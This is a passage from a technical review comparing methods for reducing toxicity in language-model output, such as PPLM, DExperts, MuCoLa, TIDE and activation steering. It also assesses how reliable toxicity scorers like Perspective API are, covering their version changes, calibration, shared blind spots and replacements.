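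The sampling rule is a better explanation. Limiting the choice to ten words may have produced part of the 2020 reduction on its own. It may also have strengthened the gradient's effect, because once an edit pushes an insult out of the top ten, the model can't write it. Under the 90% rule, the insult often stays available at a low probability, and the chance that it appears at least once grows over 25 attempts.

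Poor settings are another plausible cause. Liu and colleagues chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the original, after trying several values on 20 prompts. With so few prompts, a toxicity probability near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so they could easily have picked a bad value. They also had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model, and a weaker classifier would give a less useful gradient. They followed the original training procedure, so a large loss of quality is less likely but still possible.

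The 2021 test is better controlled than the 2020 test because PPLM and the unsteered model differed only in the steering. However, the 2020 test probably used better settings for PPLM. Running both models with the 2020 settings, the same sampling rule and 25 continuations would show how much the gradient contributed. Until someone does this, the two benchmarks support estimates ranging from almost no effect to a reduction of about two thirds.

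DExperts reduced toxicity far more than PPLM, with about the same loss of fluency. It had more training data, around 1.6 million comments, but that can't fully explain its lead, because it matched GeDi even when its anti-expert had only about 650 toxic comments to train on. It also worked on a closed model, reducing the toxicity probability of the smallest version of GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111.

### MuCoLa and the value of revising a whole draft

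MuCoLa has the best result of the methods in the table that follow a toxicity classifier's gradient. Kumar and colleagues required every draft to be rated less than 1% likely to be toxic by its classifier. Compared with DExperts with small helper models, MuCoLa's worst continuations had a slightly higher average toxicity score (expected maximum toxicity), but fewer of them reached 0.5 (toxicity probability).

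MuCoLa's lead over DExperts is small, and part of it may come from the scoring. The MuCoLa study's figures for unsteered GPT-2, further training, GeDi and DExperts are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, so Kumar and colleagues apparently copied them. Perspective's scores change over time, so comparing scores from different years could favour either method. The much larger gap between MuCoLa and PPLM is harder to attribute to the scorer. It shows that a classifier's gradient can lower toxicity a great deal without a comparable loss of fluency.

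MuCoLa and PPLM differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why MuCoLa did better. MuCoLa scores complete drafts, and its classifier is a fine-tuned RoBERTa model rather than a single layer like PPLM's. Running PPLM with a stronger classifier, or MuCoLa with a single-layer one, would help separate these effects.

In a smaller test on 100 prompts, Kumar and colleagues lowered the classifier's limit from 50% to 1%. Toxicity in the 20-token texts fell as the limit became stricter, while perplexity stayed about the same. In their sentiment experiments, many 50-token texts ended in repeated phrases. MuCoLa searches for text with a high probability, and they attribute the repetition to the language model, which tends to give repetitive text a high probability.

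MuCoLa seems faster than PPLM, but Kumar and colleagues estimate that it takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. They suggest speeding it up with larger batches and lower-precision arithmetic. A developer also has to set the length of the text in advance, which suits a benchmark with 20-token continuations better than a conversation.

### TIDE on the hardest prompts

In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE, which estimates a gradient for the prompt's embeddings from toxicity scores, with several methods that need no gradient. They used 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt. Because Perspective's scores change, they ran every method again instead of copying older results. These are the figures for GPT-2 Large, with β as the strength of the steering:

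| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.062 | 0.5% | 35.79 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

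These perplexities are much lower than those in the 2021 table because a model at a temperature of 0.1 nearly always chooses the most probable word. The low temperature probably also explains why DExperts went from one of the best methods in 2021 to one of the worst here.

RAD and DeStein can reach lower toxicity than TIDE, but at a higher perplexity. RAD at β = 50 has almost the same perplexity as TIDE, but TIDE's maximum toxicity is about a quarter lower.

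TIDE's most striking figure, that only 0.3% of prompts led to a toxic text, is partly a result of how the method works. TIDE stops as soon as Perspective scores a continuation below 0.5, and the evaluation uses the same scorer and threshold. The 0.3% therefore consists mostly of prompts for which TIDE failed to find an acceptable text within ten steps. In contrast, RAD's reward model did not receive Perspective's scores for the texts it was helping to generate.

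The average maximum of 0.156 is less directly tied to the threshold, but the stopping rule lowers it too, because most harmless texts score far below 0.5. TIDE needed 3.17 steps on average for GPT-2 Large, with nine continuations per step, or about 29 drafts per prompt. The study didn't compare TIDE with best-of-n selection from 29 drafts at a higher temperature, so it doesn't show whether the estimated gradient is worth computing.

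The experiment also leaves out PPLM, although Saglam and Kalogerias list it among the related methods. It therefore can't settle the disagreement between the 2020 and 2021 results.

Tuning may also have helped TIDE. Saglam and Kalogerias tuned its settings on about 100 prompts from the same dataset, chosen because GPT-2's continuations had an average toxicity above 0.9. Some of these prompts are probably in the challenging subset too. The researchers tested RAD and SASA at several strengths but otherwise kept the competing methods' default settings.

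At a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE again had the lowest toxicity on GPT-2 Large. Average maximum toxicity was 0.912 without steering, 0.448 with SASA at β = 100, 0.366 with RAD at β = 100 and 0.324 with TIDE. TIDE also had the highest perplexity, at 13.98, compared with 12.22 for RAD and 7.66 without steering. SASA's large improvement supports the view that the low temperature had limited its effect.

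In this setting, TIDE averaged the scores of eight continuations to evaluate each edit, which raised the number of texts per step from 9 to 72. Saglam and Kalogerias report that none of the roughly 30,000 final texts scored 0.5 or higher. That is surprising if the texts were fresh samples, because individual texts can score above 0.5 even when the average is below it. The software may have applied the threshold to the reported texts themselves.

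### Newer models and a second scorer

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested three newer models, from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). All were pretrained models without safety training, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots. To check whether TIDE had merely adapted to Perspective, they scored the same texts with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The next table shows average maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1, with perplexity in brackets. For each model, it uses the strength of RAD that came closest to TIDE's perplexity:

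| Model | Unsteered, Perspective | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.13) | 0.156 (5.53) | 0.209 (5.50) | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 (3.36) | 0.151 (4.57) | 0.206 (4.31) | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.28) | 0.144 (4.20) | 0.275 (4.41) | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 (3.54) | 0.184 (5.21) | 0.194 (5.19) | 0.123 | 0.127 |

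TIDE also lowers toxicity when Detoxify, the second classifier, scores the texts. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, Detoxify gave the unsteered texts scores comparable to Perspective's, so the low scores with TIDE don't come from a more lenient classifier. But Detoxify's scores weaken the claim that TIDE does better than RAD. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's lead shrinks from 0.053 with Perspective to 0.007 with Detoxify, which suggests that much of the lead came from optimising Perspective's score. On Llama, the methods scored almost the same with either classifier.

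TIDE keeps a large advantage only on Qwen, where RAD ran at a low strength (β = 10). At β = 75, RAD matched TIDE's toxicity on Perspective (0.146), but its perplexity rose to 5.33, while TIDE reached that toxicity with no loss of fluency.

The four models can't be ranked against one another by perplexity, because each model's text was scored by a larger model from the same family. A reference model tends to favour text from its own family. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored all the unsteered texts with a single Qwen model, Llama's perplexity rose from 3.54 to 4.46 while Qwen's fell from 4.28 to 4.09, so Llama's text went from appearing more fluent than Qwen's to appearing less fluent.

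TIDE's running time varied widely between prompts. For Llama, the mean was 9.0 seconds but the median was only 3.3, because a few very toxic prompts needed many steps. On BOLD, a benchmark of 23,679 easier prompts, there was little for any method to improve, since unsteered Llama produced a toxic text for only 0.3% of prompts. TIDE usually stopped after one step there.

### Low toxicity scores from damaged text

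A toxicity classifier can give nonsense a good score if the words are harmless. RAD's results on GPT-2 Large suggest how this could mislead a developer. Raising β from 100 to 500 cut the maximum toxicity from 0.134 to 0.062, but perplexity rose fivefold, to 35.8. A developer who looked only at toxicity would choose a β of 500, which produced the least natural text as measured by perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

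Perplexity detects this kind of damage but can miss repetition. In the MuCoLa study, FUDGE's text had a perplexity of 13.0, half that of unsteered GPT-2 Large. Kumar and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because very low perplexity often indicates repetition and a reliance on common words. Consistent with this, distinct words made up 47% of FUDGE's text, compared with 58% of the unsteered model's.

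An average can also hide a few very bad texts among many good ones. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to control sentiment, its mean perplexity was 142 for positive text and 182 for negative text, compared with 29 without steering. They traced the high means to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. The median, or the share of texts above some perplexity limit, would describe such a method better than the mean.

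### Activation steering in 2026

Recent work on activation steering, which edits hidden states as the model writes, usually reports toxicity alongside several measures of damage. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply the linear quadratic regulator, a technique from engineering. Their method, A-LQR, first finds the direction from the average hidden state of toxic examples to that of non-toxic ones. It then uses derivatives of the model's layers to predict how an edit will affect later layers. From these predictions it computes edits that bring the hidden state close to a target without being larger than necessary. Unlike PPLM, A-LQR doesn't follow a toxicity classifier's gradient.

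They sampled 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in each of five runs, and a RoBERTa-based classifier labelled the continuations as toxic or not. They also measured perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The table includes two simpler methods, ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, and Mean-AcT, which adjusts each layer separately:

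| Model | Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsteered | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ActAdd | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Unsteered | 3.26% | 8.30 | 79.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | ActAdd | 0.16% | 10.81 | 61.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Mean-AcT | 3.64% | 10.03 | 78.5% |
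| Qwen-2.5-14B | A-LQR | 0.12% | 9.01 | 78.5% |

On Qwen, ActAdd and A-LQR did equally well on toxicity, but ActAdd lost 18 percentage points on MMLU, while A-LQR lost only about one.

Skifstad and colleagues describe A-LQR's increases in perplexity as minimal, which is fair for Qwen but not for Gemma, where perplexity rose by 37%. Mean-AcT reduced Gemma's toxic texts to 0.50% without increasing perplexity. A-LQR reduced them to 0.18%, or about three fewer toxic texts per thousand, but many developers would not accept 41% higher perplexity than Mean-AcT's for that improvement. A-LQR's advantage is its consistency, since Mean-AcT did not reduce Qwen's toxicity. A-LQR did not make Gemma's text less varied, so the higher perplexity probably doesn't come from repetition, which Skifstad and colleagues call a common failure of over-steered models.

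In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage by editing less of the hidden state. They apply a fixed vector, like ActAdd's, only to the numbers in the hidden state that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples and whose current values are more typical of the toxic ones. This adds very little computation and can be combined with methods that choose which tokens to steer at.

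The experiments varied the steering strength and compared methods under the same limit on lost capability. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of unsteered texts were toxic. DSAS, an existing method that adjusts the steering strength at each token, reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST, another method, which switches steering on or off, gave a smaller improvement, from 3.70% to 2.14%.

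Fereidouni and colleagues measured perplexity on sentences from Wikipedia, not on the continuations of toxic prompts. This is a good test of whether steering damages ordinary text, where most of the harm would occur in everyday use. But their method is designed not to alter such text, so a good result doesn't show that the detoxified continuations are fluent. The perplexities for A-LQR, MuCoLa and TIDE come from the generated text.

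The percentages in these two studies look much lower than the toxicity probabilities in earlier work because they are the share of individual texts scored as toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, a rate of 6.52% per text would mean a toxicity probability of 0.81 over 25 continuations, and 0.48% would mean 0.11. Even after this conversion, a direct comparison with DExperts or MuCoLa is unreliable because the prompts and scoring classifiers differ. Neither study tested its method against PPLM, MuCoLa or TIDE, so it is unclear whether following a toxicity classifier's gradient has any advantage over their less computationally demanding edits.

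## How reliable the toxicity scorers are

Most of the benchmark results on steering depend on one tool, Perspective API. Google and Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help publishers sort through readers' comments. *When computers learn to swear*, Google's launch announcement, called it an "early-stage technology". It was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers then used it to score text from language models, which differs from readers' comments. Its developers also rebuilt it, replacing the convolutional network it used in 2020 (an older type of neural network) with a transformer by 2022.

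### Agreement with human judgements

When they built RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements of 200 texts. Agreement was 88% and correlation 0.83 on 100 web documents written by people, compared with 80% and 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2. With so few texts, chance could explain the drop in agreement, but it is less likely to explain the drop in correlation. Perspective therefore seems less accurate on machine-written text, which is what steering experiments use it to score. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% figure to justify TIDE's threshold of 0.5, but TIDE scores machine-written text, so the 80% figure is more relevant.

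An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the texts were toxic. If 5 in 100 were, a scorer that rated every text harmless would agree with the judges 95% of the time.

The usual benchmark measures magnify false alarms because they depend on the worst of 25 continuations. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the scorer wrongly gives 2% of its texts a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If these errors are independent, about 40% of prompts (1 − 0.98^25) will appear to have produced a toxic text. A steering method could lower that figure just by avoiding the words that set off false alarms.

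*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) also tested Perspective, using 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. The tweets were spread evenly over Perspective's range of scores, and five trained annotators labelled each one. Given one toxic and one non-toxic tweet, Perspective scored the toxic one higher 90% of the time, compared with the 97% that Gehman and colleagues report for its original comment data. The even spread made the test harder by including many borderline tweets. The annotators also disagreed with one another, so no scorer could match all five. The strictest called 103 tweets toxic and the most lenient only 12.

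### The same text, scored again later

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users a version number. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 to measure the effect. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of full sentences in the dataset that scored 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 in 2020 to 5,228.

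The individual changes look mostly like corrections:

| Prompt | 2020 score | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The older version apparently reacted to unfamiliar words and missed unusual forms of swear words. The newer scores are probably better, but that doesn't make them comparable with the old ones.

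Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. In the 2021 comparison, further training on non-toxic text had lowered the same measure by about as much. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied the older methods' figures from 2021 could therefore have reported a large improvement that came entirely from the change in the scorer. MuCoLa's narrow lead over DExperts, which apparently rests on copied figures, is far smaller than this shift.

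The change affected some methods more than others, so no single correction factor can convert old scores into new ones. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods and further training looked better, while PPLM's relative position hardly moved. PPLM's poor result in 2021 is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one version of Perspective.

Rankings of unsteered models changed too. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, added models over several months and kept each one's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts in April 2023, 13 models had a different share of toxic texts, which led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its own score stayed at 0.096. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions.

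Rescoring only the continuations creates another problem, because the prompts keep their old labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts, even though the models' texts were the same. This is probably because the 10,000 relabelled prompts were milder than the rest of the toxic group, so removing them left only the harsher prompts.

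Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and anyone comparing methods rescore all the texts together. Many studies did not do this, so their comparisons are reliable only where the differences are large.

### What the score leaves out

Even with a fixed version, a score's usefulness depends on what it measures. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They argue that the API was never fit for the central role it came to play. Their position paper gathers a decade of criticism but adds no new accuracy tests.

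They first complain that the definition of toxicity is loose. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions for annotators let either be enough. The link to leaving is also doubtful. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. People also differ in what they object to, so a single score can't represent all of them. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

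Perspective also scores each text without its context. This matters for steering because the standard benchmark scores a continuation without its prompt. If the prompt is "The best thing about his accident was" and the model adds "that he didn't survive it", the whole sentence is cruel, but the scorer receives only the second half, which could come from a news report.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. The 20-token continuations in most steering benchmarks are well below this limit, but an insult in the third paragraph of a long chatbot answer would probably not affect the score.

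The scorers' most serious weakness for steering is that they miss veiled abuse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all five missed too much implicit hate speech, which relies on coded messages instead of slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Perspective also misses some open abuse. An academic audit found that it recognised only 66% of hate speech containing a slur, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

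The toxicity score is less accurate when researchers use it to measure something other than toxicity. One study in the 2026 review used it to detect political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score was 0.33, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

Still, Perspective did better than academic classifiers at finding hate speech in realistic samples of social media posts, though both did badly. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective's flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw published a lot about it, so less open competitors may be no better.

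### What a score of 0.5 means

Benchmarks count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher, but researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, and Saglam and Kalogerias read 0.5 as the point where a text becomes "more likely toxic than not". Both interpretations rely on Jigsaw's calibration of the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that maps a classifier's raw output to the share of texts with that output that were actually toxic. The 2026 review objects that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and that the scores therefore do not match the probability of toxicity in any real collection of text.

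These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Calibration turns scores into probabilities, but only for the mixture of texts used to calibrate them. Suppose that a score s is correct for an even split, and that a share π of the texts in some other source is toxic. If toxic texts in both sources resemble each other, and non-toxic texts do too, Bayes' rule gives the probability p that a text from the new source is toxic:

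p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) · π / (1 − π)

| Score | Half the texts toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

In web text where 2% of documents are toxic, a document that scores 0.5 would then be harmless 98% of the time. Continuations of provocative prompts contain much more abuse, so the error would be smaller there.

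Measurements by Vidgen and colleagues support the objection. In the election tweets they studied, a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. The average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) was 0.25, the same as a scorer would get by answering 0.5 every time. It fell to 0.06 after they recalibrated the scores with their own labels. An even-split calibration could easily produce a gap this large, but so could annotators with stricter standards than the people who labelled Perspective's training data.

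Perspective's own advice also points to a higher threshold. According to *Digital Guardians* (2025), it recommends between 0.7 and 0.9 for research.

Recalibration can change which of two steering methods looks better, even though it would not change which of two texts scores higher. Suppose one method produces two texts that score 0.1 and 0.9, and another produces two that both score 0.55. The first method has the lower average, 0.50 against 0.55. If 10% of texts are really toxic, recalibrating each score with the formula changes the averages to 0.26 and 0.12, so the second method now has the lower one. Expected maximum toxicity is also an average of scores, so small differences in it may depend on the calibration.

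### Blind spots that both classifiers share

A noisy scorer would be tolerable if its mistakes had nothing to do with the steering. In most experiments they are related, because the steering classifier and the scoring classifier learned from similar labels. The problem develops as follows:

1. Annotators label comments, and they catch open insults more reliably than veiled ones.
2. The steering classifier learns from these labels, so it gives veiled insults low scores. The scoring classifier learns from similar labels and does the same.
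3. Steering makes the words that the first classifier flags less likely. The probability moves to everything else, which includes both harmless text and veiled insults.
4. The scoring classifier rates both as harmless, and the researchers count both as successes.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Out of 1,000 unsteered texts, 100 are openly abusive and 40 are veiled abuse. The scorer catches 90% of open abuse and 10% of veiled abuse, so it flags 94 texts as toxic. Steering then turns 60 of the openly abusive texts into harmless ones and 30 into veiled abuse, and leaves 10 unchanged. The scorer now flags 16 texts, a reduction of 83%, but the number of abusive texts has fallen from 140 to 80, a reduction of 43%.

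With a second scorer that detected half of the veiled abuse, the measured drop would be from 110 to 44, or 60%. That is closer to the true drop, and the researchers would see from the difference between the two scorers' results that something was wrong.

When the same classifier both steers and scores, as in TIDE, the scores reflect that classifier's own errors as well as the errors that classifiers share. Separate classifiers can still share errors, because many are trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. One public competition used about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. PPLM's steering classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comment data, and researchers usually score PPLM's output with Jigsaw's Perspective. Detoxify, the second scorer in the TIDE study, was trained on data from three of Jigsaw's competitions, so it would probably miss veiled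 abuse that Perspective also misses.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review describes a larger loop, in which some developers use Perspective to remove toxic documents from the training data and then to grade the finished model. Any kind of toxicity it misses stays in the data and also goes undetected in the test. Further training in the 2020 comparison involved the same kind of loop.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a scorer trained on labels from different annotators who followed different instructions, ideally ones who looked specifically for veiled abuse. They can also have people rate a sample of steered and unsteered texts without knowing which is which. Human ratings are a stronger check because people can recognise insults that neither classifier learned to detect. But they are slow and expensive to collect, so most studies that use them cover far fewer texts.

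### What ends on 31 December 2026

Perspective's closure will make many published results impossible to repeat. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

After Perspective's closure, nobody can score texts with it, so a new method can't be added to an old table of results. To compare a new method with older ones, researchers will have to obtain or regenerate the older methods' texts and score everything with a different classifier. They can do this only where the texts or the code are public.

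Some software will also stop working, including the Perspective-based detectors in garak, a tool for testing language models. TIDE's published experiments used Perspective's scores to estimate the gradient as well as to evaluate the results, so anyone who wants to run it in 2027 will need another scorer and will probably have to tune the settings again. PPLM can still steer as before because it has its own classifier.

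Perspective's old scores will remain in use through the datasets it labelled. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that edits several layers of a model at once. Its toxic examples are prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored above 0.85, and its benign examples are prompts that scored below 0.10. If these are the scores published in 2020, the sentence about the Indonesian football club would qualify as toxic.

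### Replacement scorers

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues built an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, because Perspective has no version numbers. The archive includes about 198,000 records from RealToxicityPrompts. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

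Researchers can't use the archive to score a steered model's output. Its main use is to check a new classifier by running it on the archived texts and seeing where its scores differ from Perspective's. Close agreement with Perspective would not show that the new classifier is accurate, since it might have learned the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and human labels or calibrated open classifiers for new evaluations.

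Open classifiers solve the problem of silent retraining, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights and repeat a measurement years later. Detoxify is the most common choice, but its definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it also rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Developers can compute gradients from its public weights, which makes it attractive for steering, but a study that steers with Detoxify needs a different classifier to score the results.

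OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories. The 2025 audit gives some reason to prefer it for detecting veiled abuse, but using it would again mean depending on one company. Users usually call it through a name that always points to the latest model, so its scores could change without notice, as Perspective's did.

Language models can also detect toxicity. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are trained to classify harmful text and take the definition of harm as part of the prompt, so a researcher can specify what should count, including veiled insults, and can supply the conversation as context. General-purpose models work similarly. For example, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of gaming communities, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as toxicity detectors alongside Perspective.

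The score then depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so two studies that use the same judge may measure different things. To make the score repeatable, researchers have to publish the full prompt and settings and use a model whose weights they can keep. The judge may also misapply the definition it is given. Researchers should first test it on steered text that people have labelled, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary comments may be less accurate on steered text, as the 2020 GPT-2 check suggests. *HateBench* (2025) tests several detectors, including Perspective and Detoxify, on text written by language models, which is closer to steered text than readers' comments are.

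In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clearly defined in what it measures. An open classifier with fixed weights is probably the best choice for large comparisons in steering research, provided that it was not also used for the steering and that people rate a sample of the same texts.

Multilingual prompt sets let researchers test a wider range of text, but they still need a scorer that treats languages alike, which Perspective did not do. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine translations of them into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation itself doesn't seem to explain the drop, because translating Italian tweets into English hardly changed their scores. A steering method that shifted a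 model's output from German to English would therefore appear to reduce toxicity even if the text were no more polite.

The archive contains about 847,000 records from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual counterpart to RealToxicityPrompts. Given the German results, the dataset's Perspective scores are safer for comparing texts within one language than for ranking languages. Any new scorer needs a separate check against human labels in each language it covers.

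## Human ratings, and effects on language by and about minorities

A scoring classifier can miss veiled abuse and flag harmless text, so some researchers also ask people to rate what steered models write. These ratings mostly confirm that steering lowers toxicity. Two studies from 2021 also found that detoxified models became worse at handling text that mentions minority groups or uses African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Average toxicity scores don't reveal this decline.

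### PPLM's test with four volunteers

Dathathri and colleagues generated 50 texts with ordinary GPT-2 and 50 with PPLM for each of 13 prompts, and asked four volunteers to label the texts as toxic or non-toxic. Ten prompts were adversarial prefixes, strings of words that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. The other three were single words for ethnic or religious groups.

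| Prompt | Toxic texts, GPT-2 | Toxic texts, PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial prefixes | 318 of 500 | 23 of 500 | below 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| Word for Asian people | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.23 |
| Word for Jewish people | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| Word for Black people | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.36 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the same direction, if steering had no effect. None of the changes for the three group names is significant at the usual 5% level. The test was too small to detect anything but a very large improvement. If 5 of 50 texts were toxic without steering, the drop would be significant only if steering left at most 1. For the three prompts combined, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 of 150, which could easily be chance.

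The drop on the adversarial prefixes is far too large to be due to chance, and it occurred with every prefix. The sampling rule that complicates the 2020 benchmark can't explain the drop, because GPT-2 drew from the ten most probable tokens both with and without steering. However, the search program had optimised the prefixes against unsteered GPT-2. Such finely tuned strings might stop working after almost any change to the model's hidden states, so random changes to those states of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for new prefixes with PPLM switched on.

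The volunteers judged only toxicity. In the sentiment experiment, steering without selection made the text less fluent, and the detoxified texts were also generated without selection. Some of the 477 steered texts that the volunteers judged non-toxic may therefore have been clumsy or repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues don't report how many volunteers labelled each text, or whether the volunteers knew which texts PPLM had steered.

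### Crowdworkers' comparisons of DExperts and MuCoLa

Liu and colleagues used 120 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to compare DExperts with unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic text. They made two pairs of continuations per prompt for each of the four comparisons, or 960 pairs in total. For each pair, three crowdworkers chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed more naturally from the prompt.

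The raters found DExperts less toxic more often than each of the alternatives, including PPLM. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and rated the two equally fluent. This difference looks modest beside the benchmark result, but the benchmark depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters read randomly chosen ones, most of which were probably harmless even without steering.

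Kumar and colleagues compared MuCoLa with DExperts in a similar way, using 200 prompts, two pairs of texts for each and three ratings per pair. The figures are the share of ratings that favoured each method:

| Question | MuCoLa | DExperts | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 8.5% | 9.5% | 82% |
| More fluent | 22.5% | 23% | 54.5% |
| More on topic | 22.5% | 19% | 58.5% |

The near tie on toxicity agrees with the benchmark, where the two methods scored similarly. MuCoLa had a clear lead on perplexity, but the raters didn't find its text more fluent. Its small lead in the topic ratings may be due to chance. The comparison included no unsteered texts, so it doesn't show how much either method reduced toxicity.

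### Filtering and PPLM on the same model

Paired comparisons can exaggerate small differences between texts that are already harmless. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, therefore had people rate texts individually. The team, at DeepMind, trained a language model of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested three interventions:

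- **Training-data filtering.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a limit and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
- **Output filtering.** The model writes up to four drafts. The software accepts the first that a separate classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring draft if none passes.
- **PPLM.** They trained its classifier for the new model and used 15 updates per token.

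Before turning to human raters, they scored the results with Perspective. These are the toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training-data filtering at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filtering | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Output filtering and PPLM | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Both kinds of filtering | 0.01 | 0.08 |
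| Both kinds of filtering and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 |

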